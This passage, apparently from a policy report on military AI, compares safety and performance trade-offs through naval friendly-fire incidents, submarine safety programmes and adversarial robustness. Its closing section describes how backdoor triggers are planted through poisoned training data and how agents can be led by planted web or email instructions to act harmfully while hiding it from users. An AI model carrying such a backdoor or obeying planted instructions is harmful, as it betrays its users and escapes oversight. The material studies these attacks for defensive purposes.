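The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Their Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but they reported that it was descending. They were fighting Iranian gunboats and expected an air attack. The airliner's transponder was sending a civilian code, but an operator reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The Navy's investigators thought he had probably left his identification equipment aimed at the airport the plane had taken off from, where it picked up a military aircraft.

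The computer may also have contributed. Craig Fisher and Bruce Kingma (2001), in *Criticality of Data Quality as Exemplified in Two Disasters*, describe how the system changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to another aircraft that was descending far away. The captain then asked about the old number. If this is how the mistake arose, he received accurate data about the wrong plane. An automatic system might also have fired on the airliner, which was flying toward the ship and had not answered radio warnings.

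Thirty-six years later, in the early hours of 22 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles of the kind that the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, were firing at the carrier's group. This time, the system had lost some of the information that would have corrected the mistake. The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

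The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. Link 16 had been unreliable aboard the Gettysburg for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. IFF had failed intermittently in several ways, such as showing out-of-date replies, and the sailors on watch did not know it was failing, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble too. People aboard believed all the friendly aircraft had already landed. They had labelled two jets "unknown" and fired at them.

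The crew did not know that IFF had failed, and this matters a great deal. If, among the earlier 1,000 tracks, no hostile track answers the IFF question and 99 per cent of friendly ones do, about 30 tracks will be silent, and two thirds of those will be hostile. If a fault then hides half of the friendly replies, about 515 tracks will be silent, and only 4 per cent of those will be hostile. A crew that does not know about the fault will treat a friend's silence as strong evidence of an attack. With a warning that IFF had failed, the crew would have known that silence was weak evidence, although the warning would not have identified any aircraft.

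The investigators still put most of the blame on people. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that sailors across the carrier's group had the information and time to prevent the shootdown. After someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer running the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. They had also had little practice with the carrier, since the Gettysburg had operated with the group on seven of the 45 days before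 the shootdown.

*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the public summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, lists a lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Yet one Navy officer told The War Zone that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing faults in Aegis. Like the inquiry into the Vincennes, the summary draws attention to the people on the ship and away from those who supplied its equipment.

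The spending is good evidence that an armed force will pay for reliability after it shoots down its own aircraft, but weaker evidence that it will do so beforehand. Air Force Times reports that sailors on the Gettysburg had repeatedly seen the IFF failures, but the carrier's group had left the problem essentially unaddressed. The failures had not done enough harm to make the repair urgent until a missile hit a jet.

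### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. Many people took this to mean that ground-based missiles had hit the jets. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet wrote that many experts suspected one of Kuwait's Patriots, and New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* drew a lesson about AI before the investigation had finished.

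Most of the later evidence points to a pilot. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report in which an unnamed American official said a Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. By 3 March, people familiar with the episode no longer considered a ground-based missile the leading theory, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that because everyone survived, the missiles were probably heat-seekers with small warheads, fired from behind. A video that surfaced later in the week seems to show an F/A-18 close to a stricken F-15E. In *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), The War Zone considered the video probably genuine but could not confirm it.

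A pilot who meets an unidentified aircraft at long range is supposed to query it by IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, fly closer and look. If the Kuwaiti pilot did fire from within sight of the jets, he made the mistake during the visual check, which is meant to catch such errors. Two American F-15 pilots made a similar mistake over Iraq in 1994, when they misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters by eye and shot them down, killing 26 people. But it is hard to explain how one pilot could make the same error three times in a few minutes, and a former F/A-18 pilot told The War Zone that he had no idea how it could happen.

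No official finding has settled the matter. In October 2026, seven months after the losses, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) listed the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire but did not identify the shooter or the cause. The case therefore can't yet serve as evidence about automation. It will look like a repeat of 2003 if investigators eventually blame a Patriot, but if they blame the pilot, it will be an example of a person misidentifying aircraft by sight.

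### Drones that nobody fired at

The Kuwaitis had reason to be nervous, because the day before, an Iranian drone had hit an American command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Radar never detected it. The soldiers had sheltered in bunkers until an all-clear at about 9:38 a.m., and the drone came through the roof some 20 minutes later, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). The only American air defence covering the port was a Patriot near another base, and it was poorly suited to shooting down drones. An Army review concluded that the service had made every effort to protect the soldiers, but several survivors say commanders ignored warnings that the building was vulnerable.

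In an earlier attack, in January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. The Washington Post reported in February that, according to an early military assessment, the drone had probably gone undetected because it flew so low. The base also had no weapons that could shoot a drone down, only electronic equipment for disabling one. Officials had initially said that the defenders might have confused the drone with an American one that was returning at about the same time. That would have made the attack a better example of the harm caution can do, because the defenders would have held their fire for fear of hitting a friendly aircraft. If the assessment is right, the soldiers at Tower 22 were in much the same position as those at Port Shuaiba. Permission to fire automatically would have saved neither group, because a weapon cannot engage a target that its sensors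 have not detected.

### Which remedies would have worked

Tighter control would most clearly have saved the Navy pilot in April 2003. If the Patriots had been out of automatic mode, readying the launchers would not have fired them. Tighter control might also have saved the Tornado, but only if the Patriot crew had been able to reach someone who knew where the jet was, because their own equipment gave them little reason to doubt the software. People aboard the Vincennes and the Gettysburg already made the decision to fire, so requiring human approval would have changed nothing there. On the Gettysburg, no one with the authority to stop was willing to use it.

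That is mainly a training problem, as is Hawley's complaint about the Patriot crews. The sailors on the Gettysburg had enough information to save the jets, and more practice with the carrier might have taught them to use it. Practice at working through conflicting reports might also have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but a display that showed the airliner climbing would have been more dependable, because it would have helped even a tired or frightened crew.

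Better engineering would have helped in most of these cases. A more accurate clock would have let the Patriot at Dhahran find its target. Narrower criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have saved the Tornado, and working IFF software would probably have saved the jet that the Gettysburg hit. The first thing missing at Port Shuaiba, and probably at Tower 22, was a sensor able to detect a small, low-flying drone. Some of these improvements would add automation, such as an automatic warning that IFF has failed. Engineers can improve how a system identifies aircraft and reports faults without giving it more authority to fire.

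So there is a good case for limits on automatic fire when friendly aircraft greatly outnumber attackers and the operator has some independent way to check. There is no good evidence that an attacker got through in any of these incidents because a rule held back a working weapon. But most of the friendly-fire cases come from wars against enemies that could send only a few missiles or drones at a time. The Army's review of Port Shuaiba describes Iran's opening strikes of 2026 as the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. In an attack of that size, an operator who holds back one correct shot in 20 could let through many more weapons than in a smaller one, while friendly fighters are still overhead trying to stop the same attack.

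## Submarine safety and naval reactors

A navy with nuclear submarines weighs safety against performance over decades, whereas an air-defence crew may have a minute to do so. The navy makes this choice each time it decides how long to keep a boat in dock for inspection when commanders want it at sea. The US Navy has applied strict rules to its submarines' reactors since the 1950s and to their hulls and pipes since 1963, and it has had one of the world's strongest submarine forces throughout. Its record is therefore useful for studying how much performance a military gives up for safety assurance over the long term.

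### The loss of the Thresher

The USS Thresher was the first of a new class of fast, quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines. On 10 April 1963 it sank during a test dive off New England with all 129 people aboard, 17 of them civilians. The Navy has never established exactly why it sank. Sullivan, then the admiral responsible for the technical requirements of submarine safety, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

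The boat had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers checked 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on condition that the checks did not delay the boat. About 14 per cent of those checked were substandard, which suggests that the boat had more than 400 bad joints in all. If each bad joint had only a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a deep dive, the chance that at least one of 400 would fail was about a third.

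On this account, a joint failed and water poured into the engine room, where the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the flooding. Spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down and the boat lost propulsion. When the crew tried to empty the ballast tanks with compressed air, ice probably formed in the pipes and blocked the air.

Some acoustic experts doubt that the sequence began with a leak. A leak at that depth would have been extremely loud, and recordings of the sinking contain no such noise, according to Cox (2018), in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents*. Something else may have shut down the reactor. In either case, a safety feature probably contributed to the loss. A shutdown protects the reactor but cuts the power that a submarine in trouble normally uses to drive itself to the surface.

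The Navy had recognized part of this danger. During a deep dive in 1961, it ran the Thresher's reactor coolant pumps at high speed so that the submarine could ascend quickly, and it did the same on the fatal dive. Running the pumps slowly would have limited the submarine's speed but used less electricity, according to court testimony described by the U.S. Naval Institute.

After the sinking, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. Within two months it had also created SUBSAFE, a permanent safety programme.

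### What SUBSAFE requires

SUBSAFE is meant only to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine will keep water out and can recover if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Sullivan told Congress that mission success was only "a side benefit".

Engineers first draw a boundary around every structure, system and component that matters for this purpose. Anyone who later works on something inside the boundary must follow a procedure called re-entry control. The people who authorise, do and certify the work all sign for it, so an inspector can trace a badly fitted valve to the people responsible.

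The signed papers, like weld records and pressure test results, are part of what the Navy calls objective quality evidence. The Navy will not certify work without this evidence, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

The Navy certifies each submarine individually, based on its design, materials, fabrication and testing. Officials review the evidence before the boat's sea trials and again before they allow unrestricted operations. Periodic inspections then check that age and use haven't worn out critical equipment. If a boat misses its inspections, it can lose its permission to dive.

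Three separate offices share the decision to certify a submarine. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but cannot relax a technical standard to save money or time. Only the technical authority, a group of named specialists, can approve an exception. A safety office audits individual boats and the organisations that work on them, including contractors and the Navy's headquarters. Any of the three can stop a certification until the problem is resolved. By contrast, the Barrier Removal Board in the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy exists to waive requirements that slow a project.

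### Sixteen losses before, one after

From 1915 to early 1963, the U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines and 454 lives outside combat, an average of one submarine every three years, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Since SUBSAFE began, it has lost only the USS Scorpion, in 1968, compared with the roughly 20 submarines it would have lost at the earlier rate.

SUBSAFE doesn't account for the whole improvement. At least ten of the earlier losses on Cox's list followed collisions or groundings, which have nothing to do with bad pipe joints. The rate had also fallen before the programme began. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, accidents sank three submarines in commission, including the Thresher, or about one every six years. But even at that rate the Navy would have lost about ten more boats by now, so safety clearly improved after 1963. Better navigation and the retirement of diesel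 boats, whose batteries sometimes exploded, probably also helped.

SUBSAFE is meant to help a damaged submarine return to the surface, as the USS San Francisco did in 2005 after hitting an undersea mountain at high speed near Guam. The collision killed one sailor, injured 25 and badly damaged the bow.

The Scorpion sank in the Atlantic on 22 May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy correctly says that it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, since it had not certified the Scorpion. The boat was due to receive its safety improvements at Norfolk in 1967. According to Bowdoin College's *The USS Scorpion*, the new procedures would have taken 36 months. EBSCO's *Scorpion Disappearance (ship)* reports that the Navy cut the work drastically to get the boat back to sea sooner. Fandom's wiki article *USS Scorpion (SSN 589)* dates the decision to the summer of 1966, when the Chief of Naval Operations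 approved a reduced overhaul and then postponed the SUBSAFE work.

Nobody knows whether that work would have saved the crew. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a court of inquiry could not determine why the boat sank, though it listed a torpedo accident first among the possible causes. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have prevented, while Naval Sea Systems Command says, more cautiously, that the boat sank for unknown reasons.

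It is fair to exclude the Scorpion when judging whether certified submarines are safe, but not when judging whether a navy will follow its own rules under pressure, because the Navy had called the safety work essential and then postponed it. Similarly, medical researchers usually count patients who never take a prescribed drug as part of the treated group, since a treatment that people skip doesn't work well in practice.

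### Complacency and forged tests

By the mid-1980s, after two decades without the loss of a certified submarine, audits had found discrepancies and several SUBSAFE components had failed. A group of senior engineers concluded that staff had grown complacent from past success and were beginning to treat standards as goals. The Navy had set up its safety office as an independent organisation in 1985 to strengthen the reviews, and the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the effort more urgent. The programme had decayed within one generation despite being well designed, but it still did better than most of the cases so far, because the Navy corrected it without deaths on a submarine forcing the change.

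Fraud is harder for such a programme to catch. In 2021 a former metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to falsifying strength and toughness tests on steel castings for Navy submarines over several decades. Objective quality evidence depends on the honesty of the people who sign it. An auditor who checks a sample of forms can spot a missing result, but usually has to retest the metal to discover a forged one.

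### Rickover's reactors

A separate organisation, Naval Reactors, oversees submarine reactors. Hyman Rickover founded it in 1948 and led it for more than 33 years. By law it is responsible for the Navy's reactors from research and design to final disposal, including crew training. If its headquarters puts off a repair, it has to deal with the consequences later, and the same director may still be in charge, unlike in commands whose officers soon move on. Two of Rickover's successors served about eight years each. Rickover believed that responsibility "can only reside and inhere in a single individual" (quoted in Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program, 2025).

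Rickover also chose the crews himself. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) told the Senate that as director he still interviews hundreds of officer candidates. New officers study theory for 24 weeks and then spend another 24 learning to run a working reactor. They have to qualify again on their own ship, and must later pass a headquarters examination before they can serve as engineer. Rickover wanted operators to know how to follow a procedure and to understand why it works. The Army had drilled the Patriot crews of 2003 in fixed routines, and they lacked that understanding.

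The reactors have a conservative design. Water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. If the water gets too hot, it expands and slows fewer neutrons, so the reaction weakens without operator action. This helps the reactor stay stable when the crew suddenly changes speed.

In 1957 the Navy tried a more ambitious reactor design in the nuclear submarine USS Seawolf, using liquid metal instead of water. The submarine operated successfully until its first refuelling, but the Navy concluded from experience that water was better for ships and has used pressurised water in all its later nuclear warships.

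Headquarters keeps its own representatives at laboratories, shipyards and major contractors, so it does not depend on those organisations to report their own faults. Laboratories examine used fuel and compare its condition with the designers' predictions, which can reveal a small error before it causes trouble at sea. Rickover (1979) included "facing the facts" among his principles in *1979 Rickover Testimony (5/24/1979) on Safety Philosophy*, which he presented to Congress two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The torpedo engineers at Newport had failed to face the facts when they trusted a faulty depth recorder over the nets.

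Naval Reactors says it has never had a reactor accident. Its reactors have run for more than 7,700 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year), according to DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief*. The accident record is self-reported, but *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency's surveys of American harbours agreed with the Navy's.

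The Navy's 7,700 reactor-years without an accident are an excellent record, but they aren't enough to establish that the risk is negligible. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as one accident in about 2,600 reactor-years. For the 97 reactors the Navy operates, that would mean an accident about every 26 years.

### What it cost in capability

Naval Reactors moved quickly at first despite its strict rules. Rickover's team had a nuclear submarine, the USS Nautilus, at sea less than seven years after he set up his office. The first submarine reactor core lasted about 62,000 miles, and today's last more than a million. The safety record has also been militarily useful, because more than 50 foreign countries and dependencies let American nuclear warships into their ports, and a government that feared an accident could refuse.

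Good records can also keep old submarines in service. The Navy recently refuelled two Los Angeles-class submarines, the first of that class to be refuelled in nearly 15 years, with reactor cores that had been in storage for several decades. Installing the cores without trustworthy information about them would have been reckless.

The Navy's record on submarine availability is much worse. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026) found that public shipyards finished only about 11 per cent of major attack-submarine maintenance on time in the ten fiscal years to 2025. Active attack submarines lost about 15,400 days to late work and waiting for a place in a yard, equivalent to having four of them out of action for the whole decade. The Navy had 44 such boats in 2025. The lost days cost an estimated $3.4 billion, mostly for crews and upkeep. New submarines are late as well, and both Virginia-class boats the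 Navy received in 2025 arrived more than three years behind schedule.

GAO attributes the queues to a shortage of shipyard capacity, and the late new boats to slow suppliers and a lack of experienced workers. It does not blame SUBSAFE for either. Still, strict certification means that fewer submarines can sail when docks are scarce, because a boat whose certification has expired must stay at the pier even if nothing is obviously wrong with it. The USS Pasadena has been waiting at the pier since January 2025 and is not due to enter a shipyard for decommissioning until November 2028. In the 1960s, when yards were crowded and demand was urgent, the Navy sent the Scorpion to sea, but it now accepts the delay, at least in peacetime.

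The Navy can also shorten the queue without giving up the inspections. Active attack submarines spent 1,518 days idle in the queue in 2022 and 166 in 2025. So the claim that the Navy preserved its capability is largely right about how its submarines perform but doubtful about how many it can send to sea. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the delay a looser safety programme would remove, and one can't be calculated from GAO's figures.

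### The Soviet comparison

The Soviet navy accepted more risk for some of its fastest and deepest-diving boats. K-222 was the fastest submarine ever built, and the Komsomolets could dive to about 1,000 metres, far deeper than American attack submarines. The navy also pursued liquid-metal reactors, which can produce a lot of power in a small space, after the Americans gave them up. In 1968 a radiation leak from such a reactor aboard K-27 killed nine of the crew, and the navy eventually scuttled the boat.

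But speed and depth explain only some of the accidents. The University of Pittsburgh counts ten nuclear accidents aboard Soviet submarines. Five happened while workers were building, refuelling, repairing or modifying the boat, and K-222 had its accident during modifications. Only four happened during operations at sea. A slower submarine would have been just as vulnerable to careless refuelling, and an American programme would require signatures and audits for such work.

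The Komsomolets was also lost to a fire, sinking off Norway in April 1989 with the deaths of 42 of its crew of 69 (Wallace, 1992, *Komsomolets*). The CIA's *The Komsomolets Disaster* calls the submarine "one of a kind". The Soviet navy had built only one submarine of its deepest-diving design, so it lost that capability when the Komsomolets sank.

According to Cox's list, accidents since 1968 have permanently removed eight Soviet or Russian nuclear submarines from service and killed nearly 300 people aboard them. In the same period, the US Navy lost the Scorpion and scrapped the USS Miami after arson in a shipyard. But eight submarines is only roughly 3 per cent of the about 250 nuclear submarines the Soviet Union built, and the country could still threaten American cities and shipping. The list covers only publicly known accidents, and it is harder to measure how much the Soviet fleet suffered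 because some other boats were under repair or had frightened crews.

Secrecy made it harder to learn from Soviet submarine accidents. As late as 2003, when an environmental group asked the Russian navy's commander about accidents aboard Soviet nuclear submarines, he admitted to only one, Bellona (2003) reported. It was the 1961 leak in a reactor cooling system aboard K-19, which a Hollywood film had already depicted.

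The US Navy has been secretive with outsiders too. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it began releasing its Thresher files in 2020 only because of a lawsuit. But inside the Navy, submarine engineers and managers study the submarine's loss every year and listen to a recording of a hull collapsing.

### What military AI shares with a submarine

Khlaaf and Myers West can cite naval reactors to argue that a country can keep strict standards during an arms race, but AI lacks several of the conditions that helped the Navy. Steel and seawater behave much as they did in 1963, so a lesson about pipe joints stays useful. A Virginia-class submarine should last 33 years, so it is worth keeping records for the life of the boat. Such records would become obsolete much sooner for AI under the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models. Engineers also can't inspect a neural network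 joint by joint. Finally, an enemy will look for inputs that make a model fail, whereas the sea doesn't adapt to a hull's weaknesses.

The Navy is the only American customer for nuclear submarines, and it can refuse to accept one. A defence ministry has the same power over missile software, because nobody else buys it, but the Navy does not have that power over a company that sells a chatbot to millions of civilians. In this respect, missile software is better suited to submarine-style assurance than a general-purpose model.

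Sharing the danger also gives people a reason to care about safety. Everyone aboard the Thresher died, including civilians. Many designers and senior managers now go to sea on each submarine's trials, so their own safety depends on the welds. Few AI developers accompany the soldiers who will use their software. If they did, it would do more to prevent failures that endanger the soldiers than to prevent mistaken strikes on people far away.

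Peace has probably done the most to help the Navy put safety first. The Navy can leave a submarine at the pier for a year because no enemy fleet is attacking. In the Second World War, when it lost 52 submarines, having one more boat at sea could matter more than another inspection. The Scorpion shows how easily urgent demand can outweigh safety even without a shooting war. Military AI doesn't have the benefit of peace, because several armies are already using it in combat.

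The closest precedent in software is encouraging. On newer submarines, electronic signals control the rudder and diving planes, much like the flaps on an airliner. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Navy engineers saw that this brought some of the same risks as in aircraft and set up a separate safety programme before any disaster. But a steering system has a small enough set of correct responses that testers can write them down in advance, which nobody can do for every scene a targeting model might process.

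An army could still borrow SUBSAFE's narrow boundary by certifying only the parts that keep a drone within its permitted area, end its mission on time and let an operator call off an attack, leaving out the targeting model. Engineers could build these parts from simple conventional software, give them their own sensors and power, and require a signed record for every change. The parts would work somewhat like the locks on nuclear weapons, which block unauthorised use but don't stop an unwise order from someone with authority. They could stay in service even if the targeting model changed every month. They would not prevent the drone from mistaking a bus for a missile launcher inside its permitted area.

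## Opponents who attack the system itself

An enemy who learns how a weapon recognises its targets will disguise them and, if that fails, try something else. The brittleness that Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn about can appear by accident, when an army moves to a new climate, but an opponent will try to cause it. An army that gives up robustness for performance may end up with neither if its weapon works well only while nobody interferes with it.

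### Average case and worst case

A recognition system's average-case performance is how often it is right on ordinary images. Its worst-case performance is how often it is right when an opponent has made the most damaging change they can. An opponent who disguises some of the targets moves the system's accuracy from the average case toward the worst case.

Take two classifiers, programs that sort images into categories. Classifier A is right about 95 per cent of ordinary images but only 40 per cent of those in which the enemy has used a decoy. Classifier B is right about 88 and 75 per cent. If the enemy uses decoys on a share q of the targets, their overall accuracy in per cent is

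A = 95 − 55q
B = 88 − 13q

| Share of targets with decoys | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 88 |
| 10 per cent | 89.5 | 86.7 |
| 30 per cent | 78.5 | 84.1 |
| All | 40 | 75 |

A and B are equally good when q is one sixth, and B is better when q is higher. An army that tested both on ordinary images would buy A.

The enemy chooses q, and will probably make more decoys if they work well. Putting decoys on another tenth of the targets lowers A's accuracy by 5.5 points and B's by only 1.3. An army that buys B may therefore meet few decoys, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that it gave up seven points of accuracy for nothing.

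Some systems face little interference. An enemy can't easily tamper with the inputs of software that schedules truck repairs at home, so q is close to zero and A is the better choice. A new weapon may also have a low q until the enemy works out how it operates.

### Decoys and disguises

A physical decoy gives a sensor roughly the same signal as a real target, so the attacker wastes time or a missile on it. During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, pilots flew above 10,000 feet to avoid Serbian anti-aircraft fire, and from that height a dummy could pass for a real gun. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019), who flew 28 missions, recalls that decoys became more common as the war went on. He writes that the same tactics rarely worked for more than a few days.

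A NATO team of 200 people later checked nearly 2,000 reported hits on vehicles and guns. It confirmed 1,102, of which 25 were on decoys, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000), whose writer had been an Air Force consultant on the campaign. Decoys thus made up about 2 per cent of confirmed hits, but their true share could be higher because the team could not confirm almost half the reported hits. The figure also leaves out the time pilots spent looking at decoys they did not bomb.

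Nobody could quickly tell how well the bombing had worked. American officials claimed 120 destroyed tanks and self-propelled guns in June 1999, NATO reduced this to 93 in September, and the Serbian army admitted losing 13 tanks. An air force that can't tell a destroyed tank from a destroyed dummy has trouble learning from its mistakes, even if it wants to. Both sides in Ukraine have also used dummy launchers and vehicles, but claims about how many missiles have hit these decoys come mostly from the side that built them.

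Disguise does the opposite and makes a real target look like something else. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, of a robot meant to detect approaching people. Engineers trained it for six days on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* reports that two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid in a cardboard box and one carried a fir tree in front of him. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, but not people who moved differently or hid behind objects.

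None of the Marines needed to understand the software. Like the fishing net off Albany, their game was cheap and quick, and it exposed a fault that more days of walking would have missed. However, Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) reports that a DARPA spokesperson called the robot an early prototype and said, without giving figures, that the next version exceeded expectations in a harder setting.

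### Altered images and the cost of defence

An attacker can also fool software by changing an image in ways that would not fool a person. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a visually altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software misread as a 45 mph speed limit sign. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek described a sticker that might make software label a tank as a school bus.

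Such small changes can work because a classifier adds up evidence from many pixels. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, and a barely visible change to any one of them moves the classifier's score by 0.001. Random noise raises the score at some pixels and lowers it at others, so most of the effect cancels out and the score typically moves by about 0.3. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can move the score by 100. Real networks are more complicated than a simple sum, but this is roughly why a system can work in bad weather and still fail against an opponent.

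The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers add altered images, correctly labelled, to the training data. This tends to make the classifier worse on ordinary images. In 2019 Dimitris Tsipras and others argued that this trade-off is inherent.

A classifier that is more accurate in normal conditions may be easier for an enemy to fool. Software that tells tanks from trucks, for example, might use the vehicle's shape, which gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time and is hard to fake. It might also use many fainter clues, such as the texture of the paint, which together give the right answer every time unless somebody interferes. A classifier that uses only shape scores 95 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, a classifier must follow the faint clues in at least four-fifths of the cases where they contradict the shape. An enemy who can fake the faint clues will make them contradict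 the shape whenever the shape is right. The second classifier then gets at most a fifth of those cases right, or 19 per cent of all cases, while the first still scores 95 per cent.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained to resist attack with ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design. The attack-resistant classifiers were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. About half of the matches were only approximate.

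Bunzel's figures allow an estimate of how many images an enemy would have to alter before the robust classifier became the better choice. The estimate below compares the most robust model on each dataset with the best ordinary one, and assumes the ordinary model does no better than guessing on altered images.

| Dataset | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, altered images | Share at which they are level |
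|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 | 8 per cent |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 | 16 per cent |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 | 32 per cent |

The robust model performs better overall once the enemy alters about one image in 12 on CIFAR-10, or nearly one in three on CIFAR-100. These tests mostly assume an attacker who can inspect the model. An attacker who could not would do less damage, so the enemy would probably have to alter a larger share of images before the robust model did better. The tests also allow only slight changes to each pixel, so a model that passes them might still fail to detect a Marine hiding in a cardboard box.

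Making a model robust now sacrifices less accuracy than it used to. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 averaged 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time, and those published in 2024 averaged about 14 points below. In two cases, a robust model did slightly better than its ordinary counterpart. But even the most robust models remain well behind the best ordinary ones, so engineers still have to trade accuracy for robustness. When an enemy may attack the system, robustness is worth more to an army than the accuracy it gives up.

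### Poisoned data and hidden instructions

An attacker poisons a model before it enters service by planting material in its training data, so that the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears. Language models are vulnerable because developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training data to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about one in every 620,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text.

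Larger models need more training text, so people had expected an attacker to need more poisoned documents too. If the number stays the same, a larger dataset gives the attacker more places to hide them. But making a model produce gibberish is simple, and Souly and colleagues did not show that 250 documents could make one overlook a certain kind of vehicle. In a smaller experiment with a different trigger effect, they also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened that effect.

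An ordinary test is unlikely to find a trigger because the model works properly without it. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models also leaves little time for a more thorough search.

Hidden instructions work on a model already in use. An AI agent that reads emails or web pages for its user takes in their text in the same form as the user's own orders. If an enemy has written an instruction into one of those pages, the agent may follow it. (A model can also act against its users' intentions with no enemy involved, but then nobody is choosing the worst moment for it.)

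*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. Attackers succeeded against every model, including in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

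An enemy can keep trying, so an attack success rate of half a per cent is more serious than an equally low accident rate. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts on the stronger model and eight on the weaker one. Successes in the contest rose roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

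The contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a real enemy would often lack. But between 44 and 81 per cent of the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked when the researchers tried them on the other models. An enemy could therefore practise on a commercial model before attacking a military system that uses a different one. The makers of several of the models took part in the study, and developers have since released newer models.

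### Whether larger models are harder to fool

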